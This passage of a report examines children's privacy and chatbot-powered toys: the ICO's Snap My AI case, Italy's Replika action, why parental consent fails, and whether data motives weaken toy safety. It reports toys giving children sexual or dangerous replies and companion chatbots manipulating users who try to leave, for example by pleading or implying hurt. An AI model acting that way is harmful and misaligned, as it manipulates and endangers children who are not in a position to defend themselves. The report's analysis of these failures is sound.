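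Snap's first four assessments did not properly explain how it used conversations for advertising, which data it used or how long it kept each kind. They also did not explore the risk of handling sensitive information, such as sexual orientation, on a large scale, or consider whether teenagers would understand what happened to their messages. Snap had written that the risks would be "compounded" for 13- to 17-year-olds, yet the two assessments it completed before the general release contained no extra measures for them.

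Snap's assessments cited a notice that told people, when they first used My AI, not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap moved this safeguard to a support page in 2023 without explaining why, although it had evidence that users were sharing such information.

In all four versions, Snap also recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted". A company that finds a high remaining risk must consult the ICO before it starts, which Snap had not done. Snap said its staff had judged the risk to be medium, but someone had entered the wrong word and nobody had noticed in the next three versions. A senior executive signed a witness statement to that effect. The ICO accepted the explanation but observed that it seemed inconsistent with Snap's description of its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous".

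Snap sent a fifth assessment on 22 November, 47 days after the preliminary notice. It traced the data step by step, set out retention periods, rated seven general risks, giving reasons, and examined My AI against all 15 standards of the Children's Code. In December Snap changed the first-use notice to advise teenagers to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer. By February 2024, parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account. The assessment also listed sending each user's age group to OpenAI as a protection for teenagers, but this was not wholly a response to the preliminary notice, because Snap had told the ICO in July that it was sending stated ages.

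The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 because Snap's fifth assessment met the legal requirements, which left no grounds for the proposed order. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) presented the outcome as a warning to assess these risks before releasing a product. Yet Snap had offered My AI for almost nine months before it had an assessment the ICO accepted, and it paid no penalty for the delay.

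The ICO decided that Snap's assessment met the legal requirements, but it made no finding on whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the conversations or kept them too long. It also did not judge whether Snap's conclusions were reasonable. One of these was that people would if anything be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine. Yet the same assessment listed the risk that teenagers would overshare and rely on My AI for emotional support, and an internal Snap document called the chatbot an "AI best friend".

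### The ICO's fines over children's data

As of December 2026, the ICO's three main fines over children's use of online services had gone to social media and image-sharing companies, and none involved a conversational agent.

| Company and service | ICO's main findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, video app | Did too little to keep out under-13s; used their data unlawfully | £12.7 million fine, 2023 |
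| MediaLab, owner of the image site Imgur | No age checks; no lawful basis for using under-13s' data; no impact assessment | £247,590 fine, 2026 |
| Reddit, discussion site | No robust age checks; no lawful basis for using under-13s' data; no assessment of risks to children before 2025 | £14.47 million fine, 2026 |
| Snap, My AI chatbot | Inadequate impact assessments, a provisional finding | No penalty; closed 2024 |

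TikTok fought its fine for more than three years before losing in court in August 2026, as Harris-Davison (2026) reports in *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*. It agreed to pay the next month, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). The case concerned conduct up to July 2020, before the Children's Code came into force, so it is weak evidence about the Code's effect.

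SCL's *ICO fines Reddit £14.47 million for children’s privacy failures* describes the grounds for the MediaLab penalty. Reddit appealed against its own fine, which the ICO announced in *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026), but withdrew the appeal in December 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine over alleged UK online* that Reddit still disagrees with the decision. Wraight (2026) confirms in *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn* that Reddit has to pay in full.

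In all three cases the companies had failed to find out which of their users were young children. The ICO could not use that argument against the maker of Ada's bear, which knows its users are children because it sells a toy for them. It would have to show that the maker collected too much data, kept it too long or used it for the wrong purpose. These questions are harder, and the ICO left them open in the My AI decision. It has begun to look at how companies use children's data, but on social media rather than in toys. BusinessCloud reports that the ICO opened an investigation into TikTok's recommendation system in March 2025 and asked Meta about Instagram's that December.

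### Italy's action against Replika

Italy's regulator, the Garante, went further and on 2 February 2023 ordered Luka, the San Francisco company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data at once. Replika lets users create a virtual friend or partner. It asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, had no age check, and did not block users who said they were minors. Its replies to minors could be sexually inappropriate. The Garante also objected that Luka could not rely on a contract as its lawful basis for using children's data, because children could not validly enter into one.

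The Garante later suspended the block on conditions, but continued its investigation and announced a €5 million fine in May 2025. It found that Luka's privacy policy was inadequate and that, at the time of the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a lawful basis for its uses of data and had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. The checks it added afterwards still had faults. It is unclear whether Luka appealed. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the language model behind Replika, including what data it used.

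The British and Italian regulators were applying nearly identical law, since the UK GDPR began as a copy of the EU's. The Garante stopped the processing first and investigated afterwards, while the ICO proposed a stop, heard Snap's reply and dropped the proposal. The Garante also ruled on the lawful basis, which the ICO expressly did not decide. The facts also differed, as Luka had no age check, whereas Snap knew its users' stated ages and had written an assessment, although it was poor.

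The EU has no single equivalent of the Children's Code. Its Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing minors advertising based on profiling, but the ban applies to services that publish users' content, so it would not normally cover a talking toy. Under the GDPR, each country sets the age at which children can consent for themselves, between 13 and 16, and Italy chose 14. Germany banned the talking doll My Friend Cayla under telecommunications law rather than data protection law.

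### AI toys on sale in Britain in November 2026

In November 2026, campaigners reported finding at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. One was a plush bunny sold on Amazon and eBay for children aged three and up. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that an adult from the campaign group Alliance 4 Children spoke to it as a young child would and received sexual replies. The bunny also offered to clone a parent's voice.

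The figure of 28 comes from campaigners, who found no evidence of testing. Some of the toys might still pass a test, and the figure does not measure how the makers handle data.

The government said it was "urgently investigating" the bunny. Amazon removed it, but another group, Set@16, says it was off sale for only about 48 hours, as Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*. On 20 November campaigners delivered a letter from 52 MPs and peers to Downing Street. The letter urged the business secretary to use existing powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until they were proved safe.

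That demand concerns the toys' safety as products. A sales ban would also prevent new recordings in households that had not yet bought one, but the ICO would still need to establish what a maker had done with the recordings it already held.

Earlier in the year, the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* had recommended tighter regulation and new safety kitemarks. BSI, the British standards body, surveyed parents and found that only 46% believed their child could tell a human from an AI. The Children's Code requires privacy explanations suited to a child's age, but a printed notice about data will not do much for children who cannot tell whether they are talking to a human or an AI.

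### Does the Code work without fines?

One view of this record is that the Code changes products without penalties. In the summer of 2021, just before companies had to conform, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for teenagers and Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default. Both companies were also under pressure from American politicians, so the changes cannot be credited to the Code alone. The law firm Pinsent Masons attributes Snap's much better assessment to Snap's continuing engagement with the ICO. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO announced in October 2026 that ten AI developers had changed their data practices. The announcement is the regulator's own account of its success and does not establish that the changes affected children's conversations.

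The other view is that the ICO enforces the Code weakly. It has not fined anyone over a conversational agent, and its inquiry into My AI did not address what Snap could do with teenagers' messages. The process is also slow when it does impose a fine. TikTok, for example, agreed to pay six years after the conduct ended.

The My AI case offers some support for both. Snap changed its product without being fined, but it withheld its assessment until the ICO formally demanded it, and produced a good one only after the ICO had threatened to halt the chatbot in Britain. The threat seems to have had the effect that a fine might have had, but Snap is a large company with a London office and lawyers who answered letters. The ICO has much less leverage over an obscure overseas brand that sells through an online marketplace and can reappear there within days.

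For AI toys, the evidence of weak enforcement is therefore stronger. The ICO could test that evidence with little effort, because every maker should have written an impact assessment before launch and the ICO can demand a copy. It could start with the 28 toys the campaigners found.

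## Why consent works badly for children's conversations

COPPA lets a company record a young child once a parent agrees, and so does the UK GDPR if the company relies on consent. Consent works reasonably well for a form, because a parent can read every question before agreeing, but nobody can review a conversation before it happens.

### Agreeing before the child has spoken

Ada's mother gives her permission on the day she unpacks the bear. The maker's notice can list the kinds of data it collects, such as voice recordings and transcripts, but her mother has to agree without knowing what Ada, who is six, will say. Three weeks later, Ada repeats to the bear an argument she overheard through the bedroom wall.

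An AI toy may also change after a parent has consented. Companies can alter the AI inside a toy remotely at any time, as Verghese (2026) points out in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, a press release for more than 155 campaign groups and experts. COPPA requires fresh consent for a material change in what data a company collects or what it does with that data. But a new model that asks more personal questions still produces "transcripts", so the maker could argue that its original notice already covered them.

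Parents can ask to see the data afterwards and have it deleted, but by then the maker's suppliers have already received the child's words. Parents also have to read the transcripts to know what to delete. A ten-year-old whose parents read every conversation loses some privacy at home while gaining some from the company.

### Policies that parents cannot read or rely on

Consent also depends on an accurate explanation that a parent can follow. The most useful recent test of this covers children's apps in general, not AI toys or chatbots. *Analysing Privacy Risks in Children's Educational Apps in Australia*, by Jin, Masood and colleagues, was presented at the USEC symposium in February 2026 and examines about 200 Android apps. Of these, 131 came from school websites, education departments and a schools' catalogue, and 69 came from Google's app store.

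The researchers searched each app's code for trackers and security faults. They then installed the app on a simulated phone, recorded about five minutes of traffic without touching anything, and used the app by hand for another five to ten minutes. Twenty apps had a separate log-in for children, and the researchers also used these as a child would. Finally, they scored the readability of the privacy policies they could obtain and compared the policies with the traffic.

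Jin and colleagues found that 89.3% of the apps contacted an outside server before anyone touched the screen. A parent who opened one of these apps to look for its privacy policy would usually have been too late to stop the first transmission. Some of this traffic may be lawful, since COPPA lets companies collect certain identifiers without consent to run their services. But the researchers also report risky data practices in 46% of the apps, such as sending persistent identifiers that the policy did not mention.

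The paper reports two figures for how often apps' privacy policies matched their traffic. The abstract puts full agreement at about one app in four. A more detailed breakdown lists 49.1% as broadly consistent and another 1.7% as free of outside trackers. In that breakdown, 25.4% of policies disclosed analytics without naming the code or companies involved, and 20.8% contradicted the traffic. Those two groups add up to 46%, the share of apps with risky practices, so the higher match rate probably fits the paper's headline finding better. Even at that rate, about half the policies would have given a careful parent incomplete or false information.

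Few parents would get that far, because the policies are hard to read. The researchers rated them with the Flesch reading-ease score, which rises as sentences and words get shorter. Only four policies, or 3%, scored above 50. The paper calls such scores "fairly easy", but the usual Flesch scale labels 50 to 60 "fairly difficult". The median policy scored 32 and required nearly three years of university education to understand.

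Chatbot developers also make informed consent harder by spreading their explanations of how they use chats across several pages. King and colleagues had to read at least six documents to learn how OpenAI handled chats. They also found that developers' help pages included facts about training that were missing from their main policies. With AI toys, parents may not even know which company's documents to read. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* asked makers to disclose their data practices and how they design and test their toys.

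### Asking after the sale

COPPA requires a company to get consent before it collects a child's data, but not before it sells the toy. Parents typically see the request during set-up. *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives* quotes a letter in which senators describe data that a parent provides "while registering the toy". By then someone has paid for the toy. Prices on Amazon's American site ranged from $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice. The child may also be holding the toy and waiting for it to speak.

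A parent can still refuse at set-up, but is then left with an expensive ordinary teddy and a disappointed child. Nobody appears to have measured how many parents agree at home to something they would have refused in the shop. Asking for consent only after purchase is the easiest failure to fix, because a seller could show the notice on the product page and refund anyone who declined at set-up.

### Friends, brothers and sisters

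A parent can consent for their own children but not for a friend who comes to play, like the party guest in the Hello Barbie lawsuit. Toys that listen whenever they are on make this problem worse.

When an AI toy records a child's friend, the company can't easily ask the friend's parents for consent, because it doesn't know who they are. It could try to discard unfamiliar voices, but it would probably need voiceprints to tell children apart, and making those also requires consent. The friend's parents have no account they can use to find or delete the recording, and may never learn that it exists.

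A transcript can also include information about a friend who wasn't in the room. If Ada tells the bear that her friend's father has lost his job, the transcript contains a fact about another family. COPPA's broadest category covers information about the child who is speaking and that child's parents, so it may not cover this fact. Ada's mother could ask the company to delete the transcript, but her friend's family could not.

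### Teenagers who agree alone

At 13, a child in Britain can consent to the use of their personal data without a parent's approval, and an American child loses COPPA's protection. A company can then treat a teenager's failure to opt out as consent. In 2025, a 14-year-old could opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations used for training, but had to find the setting first. King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out on Meta AI. Google asked teenagers to opt in, which was better but still left the decision to them.

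King and colleagues object that children cannot legally consent to training. Data protection law in Britain does accept a 13-year-old's consent, but the researchers' underlying concern is sound. A 14-year-old may judge quite well whether to tell a chatbot about a quarrel and still have no idea what a company could do with the transcript when she is 20.

Asking parents for consent instead would create a different problem, because some teenagers use chatbots to discuss things they aren't ready to tell their families. The Reddit user who tried out new pronouns with a chatbot might not have raised the subject if a parent had to approve the account and could read the chats. Teenagers need protection from the company, and it shouldn't depend on giving their parents access to the chats.

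### What deletion leaves in a trained model

If a parent withdraws consent, the company can delete her child's transcripts. Removing their influence is much harder if the company has already trained a language model on them. The model stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software gives the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and shifts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Every text shifts the same weights, so the child's influence is mixed with everyone else's and the company has no separate record of it to erase.

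The dependable way to remove what a model learned from a child's transcripts is to train it again without them. A company might do this for a small speech recogniser, but it will not retrain a large language model every time a parent asks. It can instead adjust the trained model to suppress certain information, or filter its replies. These methods are cheaper, but they may hide what the model learned without removing it.

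One child's transcript probably has little effect on a model trained on millions of texts, so the harm to that child will usually be small unless the model memorises a passage and repeats it. Removing names before training lowers this risk, but other details can still identify a child. Of the six developers that King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft described removing names from users' chats before training.

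For most parents, withdrawing consent affects only future training. Regulators can order a company to destroy a model trained on personal data, but such orders have been few. King and colleagues count three companies that the FTC had made delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on it, and none of them was a developer of large language models. Amazon's settlement let it keep models it had trained before deleting children's recordings.

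### Age labels and the chain of responsibility

All these problems arise only when someone asks a parent for consent, and some sellers describe their products in ways that make this less likely. The coalition Verghese speaks for found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site in November 2026. Many sellers had written "for kids 3+" in the title but set the listing's age range to 16 to 18.

The coalition does not explain why a seller would choose the higher age range. The seller might want to avoid the testing that American law requires for children's products, or might fill in the form carelessly. A company that has recorded its customers as 16-year-olds has a ready excuse for leaving out the parental consent step, even though it still has a duty to get consent if the toy is plainly child-directed.

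The models behind the toys have age limits too. OpenAI, Meta and xAI exclude under-13s from their own chatbots, and Anthropic excludes under-18s, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. In a letter to the FTC, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) cites OpenAI's advice that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. Yet one plush bunny listed on Amazon for ages three and up connected to general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

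These limits apply to people who use the chatbot directly, but often not to companies that build products on the same model. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's systems and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's. Google is stricter than OpenAI and forbids organisations from using its products in services aimed at under-18s, so the sellers of those five toys appeared to break its terms. But some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, so a few may not have used the models they advertised.

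The law requires the company that runs the toy's online service, normally the toy maker, to get consent. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI also requires companies that build children's products on its models to follow COPPA and obtain parental consent.

The model provider can't easily check consent, because it receives requests from the toy maker's server and has no contact with the family. But it could ask more of the toy maker. R.J. Cross of the US PIRG Education Fund told Futurism it was surprising that AI companies collected so little information at the start, and suggested they at least keep a list of everyone who wants to make a product for children.

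If a toy works through a parent's chatbot account, the provider may see only an adult user. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a paper on age checks for chatbots, notes that providers' bans on children take effect only once the provider knows the user's age.

An online marketplace doesn't have to obtain consent for a toy it only sells, but it can refuse to list the toy. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that by early December, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands and was requiring makers of AI toys to get approval before selling them. Refusing matters because little-known outside vendors sold most of the toys the coalition found, according to Verghese. The law puts the duty to obtain consent on a company that a parent or regulator may be unable to trace.

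### What did kidSAFE test?

A parent who can't check a toy's data practices might reasonably rely on a certificate. Miko (2025) announced on 2 December that Miko 3 and Miko Mini had held kidSAFE's COPPA seal for three years, and said the seal confirmed that they were "safe and privacy-compliant".

Two months later, senators revealed that Miko had exposed the robot's spoken replies to the public. The replies often included names and details of conversations, according to Senator Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*). Miko took the replies down after receiving the senators' letter.

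When the senators asked Miko how it complied with COPPA, the company cited its kidSAFE seal. In the U.S. Senate letter, they therefore asked what testing kidSAFE had done on Miko's devices before certifying them.

On its *Official Membership Page* for Miko Mini, kidSAFE confirms that it has "reviewed, certified, and/or listed" the product to meet "certain standards", which could describe a thorough laboratory test or a reading of the privacy policy. In its press release, Miko describes the programme as one that reviews and tests products, but that general description doesn't establish how kidSAFE assessed this robot.

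The exposure alone doesn't prove that kidSAFE was careless, because an engineer can misconfigure a server months after a reviewer inspects it. But kidSAFE had told the FTC that certification programmes were not competent to assess a company's security programme. If so, a parent should not have read its seal as evidence that Miko's server was secure, and Miko should not have presented the seal as evidence that its robots were "safe" without qualification. Miko still cited the certification in December 2026. kidSAFE could settle the dispute by publishing what it tested, when, and which parts of the service it left out.

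### The case for leaving the decision to parents

Parents already decide whether their children may have a phone, eat sweets or walk to school alone, and they know things about their children that a legislator doesn't. A parent of a child with a speech difficulty might want a toy to keep months of recordings so they can hear the progress. In a poll published by Common Sense Media (2026), nearly half of parents had bought an AI toy or considered it. Consent lets these families choose these toys without imposing them on anyone else.

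App controls can also give parents real power. PIRG's researchers found in 2026 that parents could turn off Miko 3's chatbot entirely, which stops the open-ended conversation. Curio's transcripts let parents discover when a toy is asking intrusive questions. But the controls vary in quality. The senators noted that Miko's time limits had applied only to its phone app, not the robot. A dashboard also normally shows the toy maker's copy of the data, not any copy held by a supplier.

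Bans can remove better products along with worse ones. Amazon removed Alilo, whose bunny had given PIRG sexually explicit answers two years in a row, but it also removed Miko, which says that PIRG's 2026 report credited it with the most consistent safety guardrails. California and New York have passed temporary bans on selling certain AI toys, which may also keep careful makers off the market.

kidSAFE's founder, Shai Samet, argues in Miko's press release that children need more technology designed for them, so that they are not drawn to riskier products meant for adults. Samet certifies such technology for a living, but the argument has some force for a 12-year-old who would otherwise open a general chatbot. It has much less for a three-year-old, who would otherwise play with an ordinary bear.

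### Forbidding some uses whatever a parent agrees to

A narrower alternative is a law that would keep the toys on sale but forbid companies, even with a parent's consent, from selling children's conversations, using them to choose advertisements or training general-purpose models on them. The company could still send Ada's words to its suppliers to generate a reply, and her parents could still decide whether the bear should remember that she likes dragons.

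This would extend a principle already in COPPA. Parents can't authorise a company to keep a child's data forever, just as they can't authorise a shop to sell a cot that fails safety rules. Consent is a good test when the person agreeing understands the choice, can refuse it easily and bears most of the consequences. Ada's mother can judge whether she likes the memory feature by watching Ada use it, but she can't watch a supplier train a model, and some of the words it trains on may be another child's.

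The table shows how far such a ban would repair each failure.

| Failure of consent | What the ban would repair | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what the child will say | Parents would not have to guess which secrets a company might exploit | Hackers or careless staff could still expose stored secrets |
| Parents can't read or trust the policy | They would have fewer uses to read about | A company could break the ban, so regulators would have to inspect |
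| The company asks after the sale | Parents under pressure could not agree to the forbidden uses | They would still face pressure over recording and storage |
| The toy records friends and siblings | The ban would protect them without anyone identifying them | The company would still have their words |
| A teenager agrees alone | The ban would protect teenagers without showing parents their chats, if it applied up to 18 | A general chatbot would still need some way to recognise minors |
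| A company can't remove data from a model | No new conversations would enter general-purpose models | Existing models would keep what they had learned |

The ban would fix the problem most fully for friends and siblings, because consent gives them almost no protection. It would do less about misleading age labels, because a seller who ignores the duty to get consent may ignore a ban too. Even then, a regulator would no longer have to decide whether a particular parent had agreed.

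The ban would also prevent some parents from knowingly trading a child's transcripts for a cheaper toy. Depending on how the law defined a general-purpose model, it might also keep companies from training speech recognisers on recordings of ordinary play, and the recognisers might then improve more slowly for young children. Companies could instead pay families to record children reading prepared sentences. Consent would work much better there, because a parent could read the sentences before agreeing.

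## Whether the pursuit of data makes the products less safe

A ban on exploiting children's conversations might also make chatbots and AI toys safer, if the pursuit of data is one reason they give bad advice or plead with children to stay. The claim is that a company will choose weaker protections if it profits from more conversation or from not knowing its users' ages.

Evidence that the pursuit of data makes these products less safe has to show that money influenced a company's choice of protections. These include guardrails (the instructions, filters and training meant to keep replies suitable), age checks, time limits and the security of stored records. A toy that tells a child where to find knives does not prove that money had this influence, even if its maker keeps every transcript, because the company could be careless about both the toy's replies and the children's data.

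Money could influence these choices in three ways. If a company earns more from longer sessions, it has a reason to leave out anything that ends a chat, such as a time limit or a simple goodbye. The operator of a general chatbot can avoid COPPA's duties by not finding out which users are under 13, and the chatbot may then give an 11-year-old the answers it would give an adult. If old conversations might be useful for training, a company also has a reason to keep them for years, so an intruder could steal more of them.

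A product can have any one of these problems without the others. The maker of a toy bear for five-year-olds can't plausibly claim to believe its users are adults, and a chatbot whose operator deletes every conversation overnight could still beg a child to stay.

### What an extra minute is worth

Suppose a company pays one cent per minute of conversation for its talking bear's speech recognition, language model and voice. It could earn money from advertising, a flat subscription or using the conversations as training data. The figures here are invented.

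| Source of income | An extra minute brings in | It costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 1.5 cents | 1 cent | Gain of 0.5 cents |
| Training data, first 100 minutes a month | 2 cents | 1 cent | Gain of 1 cent |
| Training data, later minutes | 0.2 cents | 1 cent | Loss of 0.8 cents |
| Subscription of $5 a month | Nothing | 1 cent | Loss of 1 cent |

If the company earns money from advertising, it gains from every extra minute of use and would lose a little by adding a bedtime cut-off. If it profits from training data, it wants each child to talk for 100 minutes a month and then stop, because later recordings mostly repeat what its software has already learned. If it charges a subscription, it saves money whenever the bear ends the conversation for the night.

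The subscription looks like the safest arrangement, but the company's profit also depends on whether the family renews. A child who talks for ten minutes a day costs the company $3 a month, which leaves $2 of the $5 fee, or $12 if the family stays for six months. If the company makes the bear plead for more time and the child talks for 15 minutes a day, the monthly profit falls to 50 cents. Pleading isn't worthwhile at that cost, because the family would have to stay for two years to bring in the same $12.

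Pleading becomes profitable much more easily if computing gets cheaper. At a tenth of a cent per minute, a child who uses the toy for ten minutes a day brings in $4.70 a month after computing costs, or $28.20 over six months, and a child who uses it for 15 minutes a day brings in $4.55 a month. The company would make more money if the pleading kept the family subscribed for one extra week. So a company that never uses its transcripts can still have a good reason to make a child attached to a toy.

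The risk of a dangerous reply gives the company a reason to keep chats short. If one minute of chat in a million leads to a reply that costs the company $50,000 in refunds and legal fees, each minute costs an average of five cents more. That is more than any gain in the table, so the company would do better to end chats early however it earns its money.

Few companies publish their real figures. Harrison Dupré reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (2026) that Character.AI's users typically spent two hours a day on the platform, but that its bankruptcy documents showed it did not earn enough to cover its running costs. The company may still have wanted long sessions, because investors will fund a start-up that loses money if its use is growing, and they once valued this one at more than a billion dollars.

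### Guardrails in longer chats

In PIRG's 2025 tests, all three working toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation. In the longer sessions, only the guardrails of FoloToy's bear Kumma broke down, according to Murray and colleagues. One conversation began with the cartoon character Peppa Pig and harmless ideas for a date. When a researcher mentioned a sexual topic, Kumma explained it, asked about the user's preferences and later brought up other sexual subjects unprompted.

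Curio's Grok kept to its limits in long conversations. It would talk about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but changed the subject when a researcher asked about having weapons. Miko 3 remembered so little that each question was almost the start of a new conversation. Murray and colleagues point out that this might make the robot less engaging, but that it also left fewer ways for unsuitable subjects to come up. Miko 3 is the clearest example of the trade-off the claim depends on, because a longer memory would probably have made it both more fun and riskier.

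OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model Kumma was using, had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". If so, a company that prolongs its chats with children exposes them to more risk, even if it doesn't change the safeguards.

In 2026 PIRG found that two of seven toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and that their filters became less reliable as conversations continued. According to Daily Voice, the panda gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives at home and explained how to light a match.

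These results show that some toys' guardrails weaken, but they don't show how often this happens to children. The testers were adults who deliberately raised difficult subjects, sometimes persistently. The toys also answered the same question differently on different occasions, so Murray and colleagues describe the replies they report as a sample.

### The 27% of unsuitable replies

Common Sense Media rated 27% of the outputs in its tests of Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 as unsuitable for children. In one example, a tester using an eight-year-old's account told Miko 3 about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window" and added a reminder to be safe. In another, Bondu explained to a supposed six-year-old how 420 came to refer to cannabis.

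The share of replies rated unsuitable, more than a quarter, depends partly on the proportion of difficult questions, because the researchers combined free play with questions designed to expose problems. It therefore can't show how often an AI toy says something unsuitable in ordinary use. Common Sense Media doesn't report the total number of outputs or a separate rate for each toy. It also used its own rubric, which counts both a calm explanation of 420 and a suggestion to jump from a roof as unsuitable.

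In a Common Sense Media poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media argues that the true rate is much higher, because 27% of the toys' replies in its tests were inappropriate. The two figures can't be compared directly, since the first is a share of parents and the second is a share of replies. But a third of these parents did not know whether their child's toy had said anything inappropriate, which suggests that the 4% is too low.

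The 27% figure doesn't show why the toys failed. Common Sense Media attributes the failures to developers training the models on internet content for adults and adding protections for children afterwards, which they could have done whether or not they wanted to collect children's data.

### What happens when the user says goodbye

Replies to goodbyes are better evidence about motive, because a toy that delays a child's departure gets more conversation. Two of the three toys PIRG tested in 2025 sometimes did this. When a researcher said "I'm going to leave", Grok answered "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together. When another asked to go, Miko 3 displayed a scared expression, put its hands to its face and moved as if shaking its head. At other times both toys let the researchers leave without objecting.

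When a researcher told the Miko 3 robot, "I want to play with my friends," it started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company had designed this response to win back children's attention. It may have been a fault, because Common Sense Media's tester also got an unrelated nursery rhyme from Miko 3 after naming a favourite song. The robot resumed the rhyme each time the tester pressed stop.

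Miko's on-screen suggestions look more deliberate. After each exchange, the robot displayed four more things to ask or do, and the fourth sometimes opened content that required a $14.99-a-month subscription. It displayed these suggestions to people who had not subscribed. This is good evidence that the company wanted to sell subscriptions, but it doesn't show that the company wanted transcripts.

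In a larger study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a language model play a human user on six companion apps. After an app had given four replies, the simulated user sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 1,200 responses, 200 from each app, and two people independently checked them for emotional manipulation. They identified six tactics, including implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions and carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye.

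Roughly four in ten responses used at least one tactic. Five of the six apps used them, but the wellness app Flourish did not, so a companion app can evidently work without them. In follow-up experiments with about 3,300 American adults, the most effective tactic produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye as a neutral reply did. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app.

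This is the strongest evidence that manipulative goodbyes produce more conversation, but all the participants were adults. A six-year-old might be more easily swayed by a sad robot, or might ignore it and leave. The study also doesn't establish that any company designed these replies to hold users, or that the companies wanted the data more than the time. The annoyance also matters commercially. In Common Sense Media's poll, 79% of parents worried that it would be difficult to limit their child's use of an AI toy, so a toy that is easy to put down might sell well.

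### Explanations that need no data motive

One rival explanation is that the models were built for adults, though the protections a toy maker adds seem to matter as much as the model. A model that can discuss sex with adults will sometimes do so with children unless something stops it, which accounts well for Kumma's sexual replies in 2025. But Curio also lists OpenAI among its suppliers, and its toy Grok stayed within its limits in PIRG's long conversations.

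Many makers may lack the staff or skill to add good safeguards. According to da Costa, in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG's researchers built their own teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. A company that starts this way may never test how its toy behaves in an hour-long conversation.

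Stan (2026) reports in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* that the BBC found a toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a message for someone considering self-harm. Nobody could find out who made the toy. The reply seems to have come from a filter that detected a sensitive subject and triggered the wrong response. It's hard to see how a company would profit from that mistake.

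Lack of resources is a poor explanation for safety problems at Miko, which claims to have sold more than 700,000 robots, and an even poorer one for those at Meta. Yu and colleagues cite a report that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its AI companions to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. A company of Meta's size could afford to hire people to review such a rule.

Ordinary competition could explain why toys plead with children to stay. Toy makers wanted children to love their products long before toys could record anyone. The Tamagotchi, the virtual pet that Bandai launched in 1996, "died" if its owner neglected it, and it had no internet connection to collect data through. Miko calls its robot a child's "new best friend", and a language model that plays a best friend may well produce sad goodbyes without anyone asking for them. But the best-friend role can't be the whole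 explanation, because Kumma introduced itself as "your best AI friend" and still let PIRG's researchers leave without protest.

Kumma also fits the data explanation poorly. In 2025 it gave the worst replies of the three toys PIRG tested, but it recorded only while someone held a button, offered no rewards for daily play and did not discourage users from leaving. Grok and Miko 3 had better guardrails but did discourage users from leaving. If a wish for more conversation caused both problems, the same toys would tend to have both. Three toys are too few to settle the question, but the pattern suggests that bad content and discouraging users from leaving have different causes.

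### How Kumma improved

FoloToy had strong reasons to fix Kumma quickly. In November 2025, a day after PIRG published its findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. According to The National (2025), FoloToy stopped selling the bear, carried out an internal safety audit and then made changes. By 12 December the bear was on sale again, and PIRG reported that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). A year after the first report, PIRG found that Kumma cut off unsuitable conversations even in longer chats.

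FoloToy fixed the worst problem within about a month, which suggests that its business did not depend on the original weakness. Bad publicity, lost sales and the suspension all came at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. In the invented example, this is like a dangerous reply suddenly costing the company more than it could earn from an extra minute.

Alilo also faced publicity after PIRG's 2025 tests, and told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". Its bunny failed again in 2026. Alilo charges $4.99 a month for its chatbot, and FoloToy was introducing a subscription at $4.90 in 2025. Subscription prices this similar can't explain why Kumma improved and the bunny did not. A difference in how the companies use data could, but there is no evidence of one. Differences in engineering skill, or the harm OpenAI's suspension did to FoloToy, are at least as likely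 explanations.

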